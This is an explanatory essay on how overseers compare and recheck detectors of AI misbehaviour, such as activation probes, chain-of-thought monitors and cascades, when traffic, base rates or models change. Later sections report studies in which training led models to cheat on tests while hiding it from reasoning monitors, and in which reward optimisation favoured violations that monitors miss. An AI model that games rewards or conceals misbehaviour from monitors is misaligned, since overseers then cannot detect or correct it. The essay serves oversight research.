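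False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless task, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An overseer who reviews whole tasks should therefore set the threshold based on the false alarm rate per task, and measure what the probe adds at that threshold.

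## Checking the ranking again when traffic or the model changes

A measured ranking of two detectors describes one model and one collection of cases. Rankings that follow from how the signals are built last longer. For example, a probe's score remains a garbling of the activation it reads, whatever the traffic. But if an overseer chose a probe over a text monitor because it did better on 5,000 labelled cases, the right choice could change when bad cases become more common, users send new kinds of input, or the developer trains the model further.

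### A new base rate

Suppose the share of the coding agent's reports that contain false claims rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, while the bad reports and the harmless ones each look the same as before. The ROC curves don't change, so a detector that dominated another still does. However, the best threshold changes. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the lowest likelihood ratio worth flagging falls from about 10 to about 1. The choice between detectors whose curves cross can also change. Here, it switches from the cautious detector A of the earlier example to the sensitive detector B.

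The overseer can work all this out from the old error rates and the new base rate, without a new comparison. This assumes that nothing else has changed, which is hard to know.

### New kinds of input

New inputs can change the curves themselves. The most detailed public example is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study from January 2026. The team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because harmful requests resemble requests from people defending computer systems and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions.

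The team trained most of its probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on other data, including prompts padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The team chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data that contained no long prompts. The last column below is the team's weighted average of errors over nine test sets, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

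| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
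| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

On short attacks, the ordinary attention probe was almost as good as the version that looks at windows of ten tokens. On long attacks, it missed nearly 90%, while the windowed version missed 3%. But the ordinary probe was among the best designs on public datasets where the training and test cases came from the same source, so an overseer who had tested only on cases like the training data would have had no reason to avoid it.

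Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the evidence. If a harmful request raises the scores of 50 tokens by 10 points each, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by less than 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives long harmless prompts more chances to trigger an alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens causes one 59% of the time. One of the team's designs based on highest scores wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

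These error rates come from fixed thresholds, so they don't show how far the curves moved. The attention probe flagged no ordinary long prompts, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed. An overseer who finds a failure like this should check the whole curve on the new inputs before replacing the probe.

Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed design got a similar result from short prompts alone, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No method was best on every test set. Activation monitors can also fail when people try to evade them, and the new designs did little to prevent this.

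The overall ranking also depended on the error weights. When the team counted misses a fifth as heavily and reset the thresholds, the ordinary attention probe overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 0.94% against 1.32%, even though it now missed 92% of long attacks. Some differences were too small to rank. The team trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the copy that did best on validation data. They estimated that if they repeated this process, the windowed probe would beat a design found by automated search 51% of the time.

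### What each check costs

Blackwell's theorem leaves out the cost of obtaining a signal. The overseer can include it by adding the cost of each check to the expected loss from misses and false alarms. A detector that dominates another can then be the worse choice if its checks cost more.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, a probe catches 80% of bad cases, and a language-model monitor catches 90% with the same number of false alarms. Running the monitor on every case catches one more bad case per 10,000 cases than the probe does. If the monitor costs one cent per case and the probe costs practically nothing, each extra catch costs $100, which is little to pay for preventing a serious cyberattack but a lot for catching a rude reply.

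The Gemini team estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model monitors, because the model has already computed the activations. The study describes the probes as having "comparable performance", which is fairer than its summary figure, where they appear more accurate. In the full results, the team's chosen windowed probe had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a lower one than Flash Lite.

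Combining the two in a cascade was more promising. The probe clears every prompt that scores below one threshold, flags every prompt above a second, and passes the rest to a language model. To choose the thresholds, the team first sent every prompt to the language model, then gradually shifted prompts from the two ends of the probe's score range to the probe. At each step they moved the threshold that added the least error per language model call avoided. Switching at random between two pairs of thresholds can produce any weighted average of their call rates and error rates, just as random switching fills in the straight segments of an ROC curve.

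The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it sent Flash about 8% of prompts, and rose when it sent more. In the earlier example, a cascade that matched the monitor while sending it 8% of cases would cut the cost of an extra catch from $100 to $8. The confidence intervals for most settings overlapped, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. DeepMind used the findings when it put probes into the public version of Gemini.

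The whole cascade needs rechecking when the inputs change. If a probe gives very low scores to long attacks, the cascade will clear them without sending them to the language model, however good that model is.

### Deficiency between old traffic and new

An overseer may have labelled examples of old traffic but none of the new. *Le Cam Distortion*, from December 2025, uses Le Cam's deficiency to reason about such changes, treating the old and new environments as two experiments about the same state. The deficiency of the old relative to the new is small if some process that doesn't depend on the state can turn old cases into close imitations of new ones. One such process is padding short prompts with code to imitate long ones, roughly as the Gemini team did.

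The overseer can then test a detector on the imitations. If the imitations are within ε of the real cases in total variation in every state, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the detector's expected losses on the two differ by at most ε. The overseer can also train a new detector on the imitations with the old labels.

A low deficiency doesn't mean that a detector that worked on the old traffic will work on the new. The paper's main theorem is that

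R(old) ≤ R(new) + Bε,

where R is the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve in each environment and B is the largest possible loss. The paper describes this as letting guarantees pass from the old environment to the new, but the inequality runs the other way. Signal 1 in the running example can imitate signal 2 perfectly, so its deficiency relative to signal 2 is zero. An overseer whose traffic changed so that signal 1 became as noisy as signal 2 would still see the error rate rise from 10% to 26%.

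The paper criticizes a common method that trains a model to produce similar features in both environments. When one environment is more informative, the method can make the features similar only by discarding information the other environment lacks. In a test on images, imitating the degraded environment left accuracy on the original images at 81.2%, while a method that matched the two sets lost 34.7%. In a genetics task, the paper's method estimated the frequencies of gene variants with a correlation of 0.999, the same as classical methods. None of the five experiments involved monitoring a language model.

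The paper's experiments also differ from its theory in that they search a limited family of imitations instead of all possible ones, and replace total variation with a measure that is easier to estimate from samples. The guarantee therefore holds only if the family contains a good imitation and the estimate is accurate.

Without labelled cases, an overseer can also miss a change in what a signal means. Suppose half of all answers are deceptive, and a signal that used to read "high" on exactly those answers now reads "high" on exactly the honest ones. Half of all readings are still "high", so the old readings, left unchanged, seem to imitate the new ones perfectly, even though every reading now has the opposite meaning. The overseer needs at least a few labelled cases from the new traffic to notice the reversal.

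### Further training changes the signal itself

When a developer trains a model further, the same text produces different activations. The overseer then has to check whether the old probe still works and whether a probe retrained on the new activations works. If only the retrained probe works, the representation still contains the evidence in a usable form and the overseer just needs new labels. If neither works, the evidence may be gone or have moved to another layer.

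Written reasoning can change too. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs at OpenAI: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Models that predicted text better before further training were also better at reasoning silently, and some architecture changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

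The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked similar properties while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A reasoning monitor that outperformed a probe on one model may therefore not do so on the next release.

### When the model adapts to the overseer

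Blackwell's theorem assumes that the probabilities in an experiment's table stay the same however the overseer uses the signal. This assumption fails if the signal affects the model's training. Suppose a developer penalises answers on which signal 1 reads "high", and the model learns to deceive in ways that produce a "high" reading only half the time. If the states are equally common, signal 1 is now right 70% of the time. An overseer who had left the model alone and read only signal 2 would have been right 74% of the time.

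Signal 1 still dominates signal 2 on the retrained model, where signal 2 is right only 62% of the time. The theorem still holds, but the overseer was choosing between two policies that led to different models, and the theorem doesn't rank such policies. A full comparison of the policies would also count any reduction in deception that the training achieved.

Game theorists have long known that information can lose value when other people respond to it. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example with two banks that must each borrow either today or tomorrow, only one of which is a good day for borrowing. A bank that borrows alone on the good day earns $25 million, and if both borrow that day, they earn $10 million each. If only the first bank knows which day is good, it picks that day while the second bank guesses, so the first earns $17.5 million on average.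 If a public announcement reveals the good day, both banks choose it and the first bank's profit falls to $10 million.

The first bank learns nothing new from the announcement, but it loses money because its rival now behaves differently. Extra information could never cause such a loss for a rational person deciding alone. The example shows why an overseer has to ask who else will react to a signal, though it isn't about oversight itself. A model's training can adapt to a probe used as a reward, but not to the same probe if an auditor only reads it once a year.

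*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when a monitor detects a violation. Suppose that breaking a safety rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, success earns 1 point, and detection subtracts 2. Breaking the rule then increases the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. Training therefore favours violations that the monitor misses, and more training can make the agent better at finding them. Baum accepts that a better monitor can help but argues that it leads to a contest that developers must win every time if AI systems become dangerous enough.

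This analysis of incentives doesn't establish how often training finds such strategies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one case in which something similar happened, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run that was small and not part of any production model.

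| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If actual cheating rose by the same 26% as its signs in the solutions, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, openly mentioned cases fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model mention its cheating less often, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

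The result also fits an earlier experiment in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers added a monitor of agents' written reasoning to their training reward. Light training this way made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with heavier training they learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Training can also work in the overseer's favour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair is

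rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where π is the probability the model gives to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, since the model could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code. It uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

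The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its reasoning. This lowered a language-model judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was. On one set of science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost rating.

They also started from a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a reasoning monitor.

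| Further training | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 3.9% | not compared here |
| New reward without the limit on changed meanings | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

At the start, the monitor was worse than flagging at random. The full method made it useful, and the control shows that longer reasoning explains little of the gain. But the monitor still missed more than three in five cases. The version without the limit caught more but raised many more false alarms, so an overseer's choice between them should depend on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

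The method also helped reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour in models that had not first been made harder to monitor. This can happen because the model reveals what it was already doing, or because it switches to behaviour that its reasoning explains better. A monitor may therefore do better after this training because its task is easier, so the overseer should measure how often the model misbehaves as well as how often the monitor catches it. The training also rewards any information about the output, including information unrelated to safety.

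### Signs that call for a new comparison

New models and planned changes to training are obvious times to compare the representations again. Between them, the overseer can watch for changes in the distribution of scores, which sometimes can't be explained by a new base rate. For example, the earlier probe reads "high" on 20% of bad cases and 20% of harmless ones, so the overall share of "high" readings should stay near 20% whatever the base rate. If it rises to 30% over many cases, either the model or something else about the inputs must have changed.

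A stable score distribution is much less informative, because drift in the scores mostly reflects harmless traffic. If one case in 1,000 is bad, a detector could go from catching every bad case to catching none, and the share of flagged cases would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

Disagreement between monitors can reveal more, as long as they don't fail in the same way. The ordinary and windowed attention probes from the Gemini study had similar error rates on short attacks. On long attacks, their published error rates imply that the windowed probe flagged at least 96% of those the ordinary one missed. An overseer running both could have found the problem by reading only the cases on which they disagreed, without labelling any others. In the training run that Google analysed, suspicious words became rarer while suspicious solutions became more common, and that divergence was the warning.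 A rise in disagreement doesn't show which monitor has got worse, so someone has to check a sample of the cases.

Audits can find bad cases that every monitor missed, but random sampling is slow. If one case in 1,000 is bad, about one in 2,500 of the cases that detector A doesn't flag is bad, so an auditor who reads 1,000 unflagged cases has a two-thirds chance of finding no bad ones. Auditors can improve their odds by reading more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, along with a smaller random sample of the rest. They can also insert known bad cases into the traffic. With 100 inserted cases, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% would usually be clear.

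When an audit finds misses, the overseer should collect fresh cases of the same kind before comparing detectors again. The original misses are a biased test because the current detector fails on all of them by definition, so almost any replacement would look better.
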